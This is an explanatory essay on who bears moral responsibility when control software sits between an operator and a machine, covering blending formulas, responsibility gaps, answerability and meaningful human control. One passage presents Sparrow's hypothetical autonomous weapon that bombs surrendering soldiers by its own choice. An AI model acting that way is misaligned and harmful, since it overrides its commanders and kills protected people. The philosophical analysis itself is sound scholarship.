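# Moral responsibility when a control algorithm sits between a human operator and a machine

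## Controllers between people and machines, and what responsibility requires

A controller, or control algorithm, is software that turns a person's input and sensor readings into commands to a machine. Aircraft, cars, weapons, powered wheelchairs and artificial limbs all contain controllers. The operator is the person whose commands or supervision direct the machine while it runs, such as a pilot, a driver or the wearer of a prosthesis. In an older machine, a cable or rod connected the operator's lever to the moving part, so moving the lever moved the part directly. A controller removes that direct link, so the machine may do less than the operator commanded, or something the operator never commanded. If somebody then gets hurt, it is unclear who is morally responsible, and philosophers, engineers, psychologists and courts have each approached the problem with different methods.

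*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) defines having control as influencing a situation so that it develops towards, or stays within, what the controlling party prefers. In the paper's example, two people carrying a table both influence where it goes. If a small wagon replaces one of them, the remaining person controls the table alone, with some help bearing the weight. If the replacement is instead a robot that senses obstacles and steers around them, the person and the robot share control. A party's control authority is the extent to which its input can determine what happens.

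### How a controller can intervene

A controller can correct an operator's command. Some military aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to hold steady by hand, so a computer makes rapid adjustments while the pilot steers. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that these aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails.

A controller can limit a command. Intelligent speed adaptation cuts a car's engine power to keep the car within a safe or legal speed, however hard the driver presses the pedal. Some robots use software that intervenes less, which *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes. This software alters the operator's command only when a collision would otherwise be inevitable.

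Blending is common in assistive wheelchairs. The user pushes a joystick, obstacle-avoidance software computes its own movement, and the motors receive a mixture of the two. Lane-keeping assistance in cars similarly applies a guiding torque to the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it, so the two forces together determine the wheel's position.

With adaptive cruise control, the driver switches the system on, the software keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and the driver later takes back control. But the operator does not always choose when control passes. Emergency braking, for example, starts by itself and overrides whatever the driver is doing.

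In the last arrangement, the controller runs the machine. In a pipeline control room, for example, software holds pressures and flows at their set values while an operator watches the screens and changes a setting when something looks wrong.

Engineers call the last arrangement supervisory control. They call it traded control when authority passes back and forth, and shared control when the operator and controller act on the machine at the same time. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, trace the contrast between sharing and trading to work by Sheridan and Verplank on undersea robots in the 1970s. Their narrower definition of shared control covers only tasks that either the human or the machine could carry out alone under ideal circumstances, so it excludes the unstable aircraft. This exclusion matters for blame because a pilot who cannot fly without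 the computer cannot refuse its help.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink complain, however, that even specialists use "shared control" loosely, for any system in which imperfect automation leaves the human a vital role. A single car can also combine several arrangements. When the steering wheel applies a guiding torque and cruise control is on, the driver shares control of the steering with the automation and trades control of the speed with it.

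### The blending formula

Blending has a simple formula:

u = (1 − a)·h + a·c

Here h is the operator's input, c is the controller's input, u is the command that reaches the machine, and a is the controller's authority, a number between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, used this form to describe help for people steering robot arms, and showed that many earlier methods fit it. The operator has full control when a is 0, and the controller has full control when a is 1. An all-or-nothing switch between the two is therefore a special case, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) also observes.

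Take a wheelchair, and let positive numbers mean a turn to the right. The user pushes the joystick right, h = +2. The software has detected something ahead and computes a left turn, c = −3. The controller's authority is 0.7. Then

u = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−3) = 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5

The chair turns left while its user is pushing right. Suppose it hits someone standing on the left.

Who turned the chair left? The user commanded a right turn, but the push still affected the outcome. With the joystick at rest, the command would have been −2.1, a sharper left turn, and a push of more than +7 would have sent the chair right. The controller's command was −3, so the chair did not follow the controller's path either. The direction also depended on a. With these two inputs, the commands cancel at a = 0.4, and below that the chair turns right. An engineer who chose 0.7 rather than 0.3, perhaps years earlier,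 determined the direction of this turn without knowing anything about this corridor or who would be standing in it.

Trautman (2015) points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If the user steers right around a pillar straight ahead (+2) and the software steers left around it (−2), blending the commands with equal authority gives 0, which leads straight into the pillar, though either command alone would have avoided it. Trautman also proves that this kind of blending is in general not the best available method on a joint measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. This bears on the responsibility of a designer who chooses it, since better alternatives may exist.

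In real systems, *a* is rarely fixed. Dragan and Srinivasa made it depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal, reasoning that the robot should do what the user wants rather than what the user commands. In their "timid" setting, the robot's share rose with confidence but never reached full control, while in the "aggressive" setting the robot took over once confidence passed a threshold. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a current robot system, shifts authority from moment to moment. It increases the operator's share when the two inputs disagree, when the robot's policy is uncertain or when the operator pushes hard, and it smooths the changes over time. To determine after an accident how much control the operator had, investigators would need the value of *a* at that instant, which the machine may not have recorded.

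Some designs have no such number. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes one called policy shaping, in which the operator and the controller work in series. The controller takes account of the operator's command, but only the controller's output reaches the robot. The formula also does not describe the lane-keeping torque, where the mixing happens at the steering wheel and the driver can feel it and push back.

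### Senses of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish them, and *Hart on Responsibility* lists four: role, causal, liability and capacity. Douer and Meyer (2018) use a similar list for automated systems in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*: role, causal, moral and liability responsibility.

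You are causally responsible for an outcome if you contributed to it. If a child runs into you in a hallway and you stumble into a vase, you helped to break it, but nobody should blame you. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) uses that case to separate causal from moral responsibility, which concerns whether others can rightly hold you to account. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a position, such as a driver's duty to watch the road or a manufacturer's duty to test the brakes. Legal responsibility is exposure to punishment or to a claim for damages, and it can be wider or narrower than moral responsibility. English courts have convicted people of polluting water when they could not reasonably have known they were doing it. Criminal damage in English law requires intention or recklessness, so a person who breaks the vase through mere carelessness may deserve blame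 without having committed a crime.

The same work also distinguishes answerability from liability to blame. Someone is answerable if they can rightly be asked to explain and justify what happened. Suppose you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour admits having driven into it. You should not blame the neighbour yet, but you can demand an explanation, and the neighbour would wrong you by shrugging and walking off. If the neighbour swerved to avoid a child, or the steering failed despite careful maintenance, they are not to blame. If the steering failed because they had neglected the maintenance, they are culpable, meaning that they deserve blame.

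If the neighbour's car had a controller, the neighbour could answer, "The software turned the wheel." That is the same sort of answer as "the steering failed", and it might be a good one, but the neighbour may have no way of knowing whether it is true. The owner of the damaged car would then have to ask the manufacturer, who holds the data but was not there.

The responsibility discussed so far is for things that have already happened. Responsibility can also look forward, as a duty to bring something about or prevent it. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates both kinds with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. The marksmen and their commanders had a duty before the shooting to protect the lives of bystanders, relatives and police, and afterwards one can ask what they must account for. The two kinds are connected because neglecting a forward-looking duty is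 a common reason for blame. But a duty can also exist without blame, as when a manufacturer has a duty to repair a fault that no one could have blamed it for missing.

### Three conditions, and how a controller strains them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for backward-looking moral responsibility that most accounts share. The person must have causally contributed to the outcome, been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and been free to choose how to act. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the last two, the requirements of understanding and control, from Aristotle to Hart. Some accounts list more conditions. *Gone with the Wind*, on contamination from genetically modified crops, includes wrongdoing, which matters because a person can cause a harm knowingly and freely without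 doing anything wrong.

**Causal contribution.** A controller brings more people into the chain of causes. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a similar range of causes.

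Douer and Meyer tried to put a number on the operator's share. Let Z be the action that the whole system takes, and let Y stand for everything the automated part has sensed, computed and selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then

human share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know everything about the automation. If an operator always does what an alarm indicates, no uncertainty remains, so the human share is 0 even though the operator pressed the button every time. If the alarm sounds half the time and the operator goes against it in one case in ten, both when it sounds and when it is silent, the share is about 0.47. Douer and Meyer applied the model to weapons and found that the human share is often low even when designers assign major functions to the human.

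The result is a good reason to distrust the phrase "human in the loop". But the measure has limits as a guide to blame. It averages over all the situations the system might meet, so it cannot divide up the blame for a single accident. An operator who ignored the automation and tossed a coin would also score a perfect 1, because the measure captures the operator's influence regardless of whether they used it well.

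Responsibility requires knowledge, and operators often do not know what the controller is doing. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students steer a robot arm to grasp objects, and some of them followed the arm's movements without realising that they were not in control. Eight people are too few to show how common this mistake is, but the study shows that it can happen when the help is good. Warnings do not always prevent such ignorance. One Therac-25 operator testified to having grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so missed the one that mattered. In a silent failure, the controller makes an error that triggers no warning, so the operator has no message to notice.

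Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. A driver who never opened the manual has a weaker excuse. Designers know far more about the controller than the driver does, but they write it in advance and seldom see the situations it acts in.

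**Freedom to act otherwise.** Some controllers exist to remove options. An alcohol lock keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Emergency braking can act against the driver's wishes. In the wheelchair example, a user who could push no harder than +2 could not make the chair turn right.

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires alternatives. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, Black stands ready to make Jones perform some action if Jones shows signs of not doing it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible, although he could not have done otherwise. Critics reply that Jones still had an alternative of a sort, since he could have shown reluctance.

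A controller can play Black's role. If a driver deliberately steers into a rival's parked car, the driver is plainly to blame, even if faulty software would have steered the car there anyway. The wheelchair's controller, however, did produce the turn, against the user's push, and Frankfurt's argument gives no reason to blame the user for that. The user might still have to answer for an earlier choice, such as switching on the assistance in a crowded corridor after reading that it was unsafe there.

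If nobody meets all three conditions, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible but no one is.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophers can work out what blame requires, whether responsibility gaps exist and what counts as meaningful human control. Such control roughly means that a system responds to human reasons and that someone who understands it takes responsibility for its behaviour. Philosophical argument cannot establish what a particular driver understood. Accident investigations come closer because they reconstruct what the controller and the crew did in a real case, but finding causes is different from finding fault. Experiments on operators measure what people notice, how quickly they can take over and whether they feel that a movement was their own. These results bear on the operators' knowledge and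 freedom.

Experiments can show whom observers blame and reveal a bias towards the human or the machine, but a majority of participants can be wrong about who deserves blame. Surveys of experts and of people who use brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands, record how those closest to the technology see their own responsibility. Court decisions and statutes determine who must pay or face punishment, sometimes without any finding of fault. Engineering practice shows which warnings, overrides and safe shutdowns designers can build, and therefore what operators or bystanders can reasonably demand of them.

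## The argument that no one may be responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will cause harms for which it is unfair to blame anybody. Much of what philosophers have since written about blame and machines builds on or disputes this argument.

The first premise is that responsibility requires control. A person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have real alternatives. The second premise is that control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for anything within that description, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. If you burn down your house while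 using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The third premise is that less control means less responsibility, and the fourth is that the operator and the manufacturer both have less control over a machine that keeps learning. Such a machine therefore causes some harms for which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

### The vehicle on Mars

Matthias's main example is a vehicle exploring Mars. At first a NASA technician steers it from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician could not see properly or react in time, so Matthias holds neither the technician nor anyone else responsible. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

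The vehicle could also have a fixed control program that steers around obstacles, as NASA's Pathfinder rover did. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that no manual command sent it there, but the programmer has no such defense. Matthias mentions this version only in passing, but his account of conventional programming covers it. The programmer wrote every statement in the program, can inspect and change each one, and can explain how the whole thing works, so any error is the programmer's.

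In the last version, the program learns. After the vehicle crosses a stretch of ground, the program stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how easy the crossing was. When a similar image comes up, the program uses that estimate to plan a route. The vehicle ends up in a hole again. The operator has the same defence as before, but now the programmer has a defence too. The programmer chose a suitable method, implemented it correctly and sensibly assumed that ground that looks alike is equally easy to cross. The vehicle went wrong because of records it collected on Mars, after the programmer had finished.

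So the operator can deny control once any program steers the vehicle, and the programmer can deny it once the program learns. Both claims are somewhat oversimplified. An operator who sends the vehicle into a field of craters, knowing that it avoids obstacles poorly, has helped cause its loss even if no command directed it into a crater. And the programmer may be blameless even if the program doesn't learn, for example if sand covered the crater and no available sensor could have detected it.

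Matthias insists that a programmer can foresee that a learning program will make some mistakes. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make them, so they are part of the design. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will settle at the best overall level. Matthias argues that this statistical assurance is no guarantee against a particular error, and that the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this one.

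Suppose a company sells 10,000 household robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone during its lifetime. The company should expect about ten injuries, though it cannot tell which robots will cause them. Matthias's reasoning implies that the company is not responsible for any particular injury, but one could just as well say that it knowingly caused about ten. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without properly advertising the dangers. A good deal of the later dispute is about how much follows from that concession.

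Matthias thinks that having a person watch the machine often fails as a remedy, because the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast, as with software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. In other cases, supervision defeats the machine's purpose. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote village is there because the village has no pathologist who could check its results. Matthias also thinks society will not give up such machines.

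In the Mars example, nobody is responsible when the technician steers into the hole either, and Matthias calls that an accident. It is unclear why the learning vehicle's fall is not also just an accident. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that a responsibility gap has two parts: nobody is responsible, and somebody needs to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. Matthias argues at length for the first part and says much less about the second.

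### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a hypothetical case to argue that somebody needs to be responsible. An airborne weapon run by sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes.

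Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk. The more the weapon learns and chooses for itself, the less responsible they are for its choices, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. This works for artillery, because an officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. But shells do not choose their targets, and if the weapon really does, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the officer for its choice.

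The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, which Matthias does not consider. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the capacity to be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not punish the robot unless it suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Child soldiers show that an agent can make choices its commanders do not control and still not be responsible for them, in their case because they are too young.

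Matthias concludes that society must find some way to deal with the responsibility gap, while Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed and why. Accidental deaths for which no one can fairly be held responsible also fail this condition, but he treats them as regrettable and inevitable. He rules out weapons when typically no one can be held responsible for the killings they carry out.

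Sparrow does not think that human approval removes the difficulty either. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire, but the pilot relies on icons that software has already sorted into friend and foe. If the software sorted them wrongly, it is unclear how much of the mistake was the pilot's. An ordinary driver with lane-keeping assistance is much more like this pilot than like the vengeful robot.

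The argument about robots has a narrow scope. Sparrow accepts that the comparison with artillery may be close enough for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he leaves it unclear what more a weapon must do to count as really choosing. A lane-keeping system has no reasons of its own in his sense. The premise about just war does not apply to roads either. A traffic death calls for an explanation, but few people think that driving is permissible only if someone is to blame for every such death.

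### Accidents and acceptable risk

Perhaps ordinary ways of dealing with accidents are enough. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) summarises the view as holding that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can already deal with new machines. It also reports the philosopher Sebastian Köhler's comparison of autonomous machines to trained dogs. People can use a dog responsibly or irresponsibly, and the remaining hard cases are accidents. The comparison is good because dogs also learn, and their owners cannot inspect what they have learned.

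Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a related argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller about bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as is technically feasible, both in total and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the argument comes close to assuming what it has to prove, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for learning systems, as engineers have for bridges. They also warn against leaving the standard to engineers. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, because a profession can be too lenient with itself.

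Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also object that a low accident rate cannot turn a wrong into an accident, since an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong. That is true of the employee, but it does not settle whether any person did wrong in the machine's case.

Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that an older disagreement underlies this exchange. One view is that people are responsible or not as a matter of fact, and practices such as blame and resentment should follow the facts. The other is that the practices come first, and being responsible means being a proper target of them. On the second view, society can adapt its practices to learning machines, much as Tigard supposes. On the first, if no one meets the conditions for responsibility, adapting the practices would only lead people to routinely blame the innocent.

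Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, agree that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the others is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They worry instead that a machine may pose more risk than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate.

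One example is the wheelchair that turned left against its user's push. Its controller had enough authority to turn the chair, but if it could not detect a person standing on the left, it lacked the control a careful driver would have had. An engineer can find and fix this gap before it hurts anyone, which is a real advantage over arguing about blame afterwards. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which raises the dispute about bridges again. And when a machine with an acceptable level of risk does injure someone, the victim still has no one to talk to, even though there was no control gap.

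Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The split makes sense because problems of knowledge, such as a missing data log, call for different repairs from problems of control, such as a joystick too weak to overrule the software. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) concludes, like earlier sceptics, that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap.

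### The decision to use the machine

Even if nobody controlled the vehicle's turn into the hole, somebody decided to send it. Johannes Himmelreich, who denies the gap, argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Even Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who believe in gaps, accept a version of this. They hold that a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. So can a car company's manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

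Sparrow objected that the officer would be blamed for a choice the weapon made. But the officer chose to release a weapon whose choices nobody could control. If that was reckless, it is fair to blame the officer for it.

Using a machine that is known to be capable of harm is not always reckless. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke give the example of a traveller who knows that muggers exist, takes due care and is mugged anyway. Knowing about the risk does not make the traveller responsible for the mugging. The parallel is loose, since the traveller risked only their own safety and the mugger is plainly to blame. Still, it shows that knowing a harm is possible is not enough for blame, because the risk must also have been unreasonable. A hospital that installs a thoroughly tested surgical robot for good reasons may have made no mistake, and the robot may still injure a patient.

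The reply also works better for generals and managers than for ordinary operators, who may have no idea what risk they are taking. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke nevertheless want to hold users responsible. In their view, only those who can bear blame for violating other people's rights may act freely in society. Machines cannot bear blame, so a machine acts on freedom borrowed from its user, who bears the responsibility in advance. They expect this to make users more careful and, indirectly, to push companies towards safer products. It may well have those effects, but it is hard to reconcile with the condition that a responsible person must have been able to know what would happen, and it is harsh on someone who depends on a powered wheelchair and never chose its software.

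### Answering without being at fault

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a senior officer should accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding high office. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating. Blame implies fault, and agreeing to accept blame does not put an officer at fault. The officer would deserve blame only for having been careless, and would then deserve it even without the agreement.

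Volunteering to answer for a harm is more plausible. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener (2025) is a later book about the case. The driver does not deserve blame, yet it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener concludes that "strict moral answerability" exists. Under it, you must answer for a harm if you caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if you did everything the duty required. The child's parents can demand that the driver acknowledge his part and tell them whether he took care.

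By this standard, too many people are responsible for a crash involving an autonomous vehicle. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the software speeds the car up and it skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it too.

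Kiener admits that this is awkward in practice, because nobody can call all of these people to account and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. Volunteering helps, because someone who steps forward gives others permission to single them out. Volunteers were already answerable, so stepping forward does not create their responsibility. But people may not step forward, and a company's lawyers might well advise against it.

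Critics can say that victims also want someone to blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harms they help to cause, it is hard to see why anyone needs blame as well, unless the answers reveal a fault. But when a controller is involved, the answers may not explain much. Dan can say that he took care, but not why the car sped up. Kiener does not require a detailed report, though a grieving family might require one.

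### Giving the machine a share, or leaving the gap open

Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, considers giving the machine part of the responsibility. In a driving lesson, the learner and the instructor drive together, but the instructor bears more responsibility because he or she foresees more and can intervene when things get dangerous. If an assistance system of equal ability replaced the instructor, by the same standard it should bear more responsibility than the learner, yet under existing social rules only humans can bear any. Strasser suspects that these rules are out of date because they treat every machine as a tool.

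Strasser's proposal applies where both parties can intervene, so it suits shared control better than a machine that a person merely starts. It also allows for the possibility that the controller had the greater influence on what happened. But it assumes that a machine without consciousness can be a minimal moral agent, and Strasser concedes that nobody knows what punishing one would mean. She suggests liability insurance as a stopgap, though a person or company would have to buy the policy, so humans would still pay.

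Strasser leaves open whether a machine's share of responsibility would reduce the driver's. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, thinks responsibility does not divide in this way. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. On that view, a machine's responsibility would not reduce anyone else's. A driver who had no time to intervene has that excuse whether or not the machine is a moral agent.

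In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something of moral importance, and whoever chooses has to live with it. If a doctor has one free bed and two dying patients, handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that burden, provided that people accept the resulting gap. The argument is humane, but it covers few cases. The vehicle on Mars faced no dilemma, and neither does a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Gaps also have a drawback, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, because people who can escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

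### Four gaps in one crash

So far "the gap" has mostly meant a gap in blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps. A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and nobody can legitimately be blamed. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer-assisted diagnosis. This kind of accountability is close to answerability, as described in the previous section. A public accountability gap exists when the public cannot get the explanations that officials owe it. In some American states, for example, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the software that allocated welfare benefits. An active responsibility gap exists when designers, managers or users do not recognise their forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared values, or lack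 the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car under computer control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, recounts the federal investigators' findings. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact but changed its classification of her several times. By design, it did not brake in an emergency unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying enough attention. The company's poor safety culture contributed to the death.

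The driver's main job was to watch the road, so the driver seems open to blame. If that blame is fair, the crash does not leave a complete culpability gap. But blaming the driver alone might make the driver a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Even if the driver accepts the blame and apologises, the pedestrian's family still does not know why the software kept changing its classification, or why anyone thought it wise to suppress the braking. The driver probably cannot tell them. Engineers might be able to, but the moral accountability gap stays open unless they do. Parks adds that neither the algorithm nor any Uber executive could apologise in person, and regards it as a further harm that there is no one to answer.

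Even if the engineers explain everything, the public can still ask why officials allowed the test on an ordinary road and what they knew about the braking. An investigators' report gives the public many of the facts, but it is not the officials' own justification.

Active responsibility was missing before the crash because nobody saw it as their task to make sure that the driver was watching if the car would not brake by itself. Better training and a better safety culture could close this gap for the next car, but they would not give the family an explanation. A complete explanation would close the accountability gap, but it might show that everyone had acted reasonably and that nobody was culpable.

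This makes some of the earlier disagreements look smaller. Kiener's answerability addresses the second gap but not the first. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are mostly concerned with the fourth, the duty to build acceptable machines. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that such distinctions distract from the urgent question of whom to blame. In the Tempe case, though, blaming the driver is easier than settling the other kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps by designing for meaningful human control, whose conditions they call tracking and tracing.

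### Whether the controller has to learn

Under Matthias's argument, the programmer has an excuse only if the controller learns, but the operator can have one even if the controller is fixed. An operator who does not understand a fixed controller lacks the same knowledge as one who does not understand a learning controller. If a car swerves and the driver had no way to expect it, the driver's excuse is equally good whether or not the controller learns.

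With a fixed controller, blending the operator's command with the software's can steer a wheelchair into a pillar that either command alone would have avoided. Because the controller does not learn, its designer could have found the problem with pencil and paper. The operator may be blameless, but somebody knew enough to foresee the collision, or should have, so this is a case of possible negligence rather than a gap in responsibility.

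The argument is more complicated when a system has several designers. Matthias writes as if one programmer knew the whole program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company and several public agencies. They argue that such networks can create culpability gaps even without any learning, as bureaucracies and corporations did before them. Each contributor might understand one part while nobody understands how the parts interact. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people may be able to explain a very complex system only after the event, slowly and to a few specialists, which doesn't help someone who had to predict what it would do. So a fixed controller can create a gap if its complexity leaves no one, rather than just the operator, in a position to foresee the harm.

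The designer's excuse is stronger when the system learns, and stronger still when it keeps learning during use. Matthias distinguishes a neural network that finishes its training before use from a system that continues to learn while it works. Nobody can read the finished network like an ordinary program, but the manufacturer can test the exact version it sells as often as it likes. A test of a system that is still learning shows only how it behaved at the time.

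## When an operator counts as being in control

Matthias held that a responsible person must have real alternatives. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a different test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about ordinary human action: you are responsible for an action if you had "guidance control" over it. You have guidance control when the mechanism that produced the action, meaning your process of deciding, responds to reasons and is your own.

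A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a good range of circumstances, it would lead you to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and at least sometimes to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of rescue and agrees that helping is right, but whose phobia keeps them from going out. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns how the mechanism works, not whether the person had other options. So Jones has guidance control in Frankfurt's example, because his own deliberation produced the act and Black never stepped in.

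A mechanism is your own if you have taken responsibility for it. Taking responsibility requires you to see that your choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to you because of those effects, and your evidence must support both beliefs. If you decide something important by tossing a coin, you cannot blame the coin, because you knew you were relying on chance. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the mechanism is not their own, because someone else created it.

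A driver in an ordinary car usually meets both requirements. But if a controller alters the steering, the car's movement depends partly on software that the driver did not write and may not understand.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They wanted to define precisely "meaningful human control", a phrase that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Campaigners and governments had adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. It was at least supposed to exclude cases where a person is present but has no real influence, such as an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

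Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them or otherwise react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

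The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, your belief tracks the truth if you would hold it were it true and would not hold it were it false. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It seemed to work perfectly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A machine like this cannot reliably act on anyone's reasons, because it does not respond to the facts on which those reasons depend.

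"Tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver is unfit to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people, so responsibility for what a machine does may trace back to someone who was nowhere near it.

### A car that swerves against its driver

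Suppose a driver steers right to change lanes. The controller overrules the steering and swerves left, and the car hits a van.

Perhaps the car's camera had detected a cyclist on the right whom the driver had not seen. The driver intended to move right, but also intended to get home without hitting anyone. The controller overrode the immediate intention and served the broader one, so the car tracked the driver's reasons while doing the opposite of what the driver commanded. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can also track immediate reasons perfectly and fail to track more distant ones. A car with no controller would have failed in this way, because it would have followed the driver's command and turned into the cyclist.

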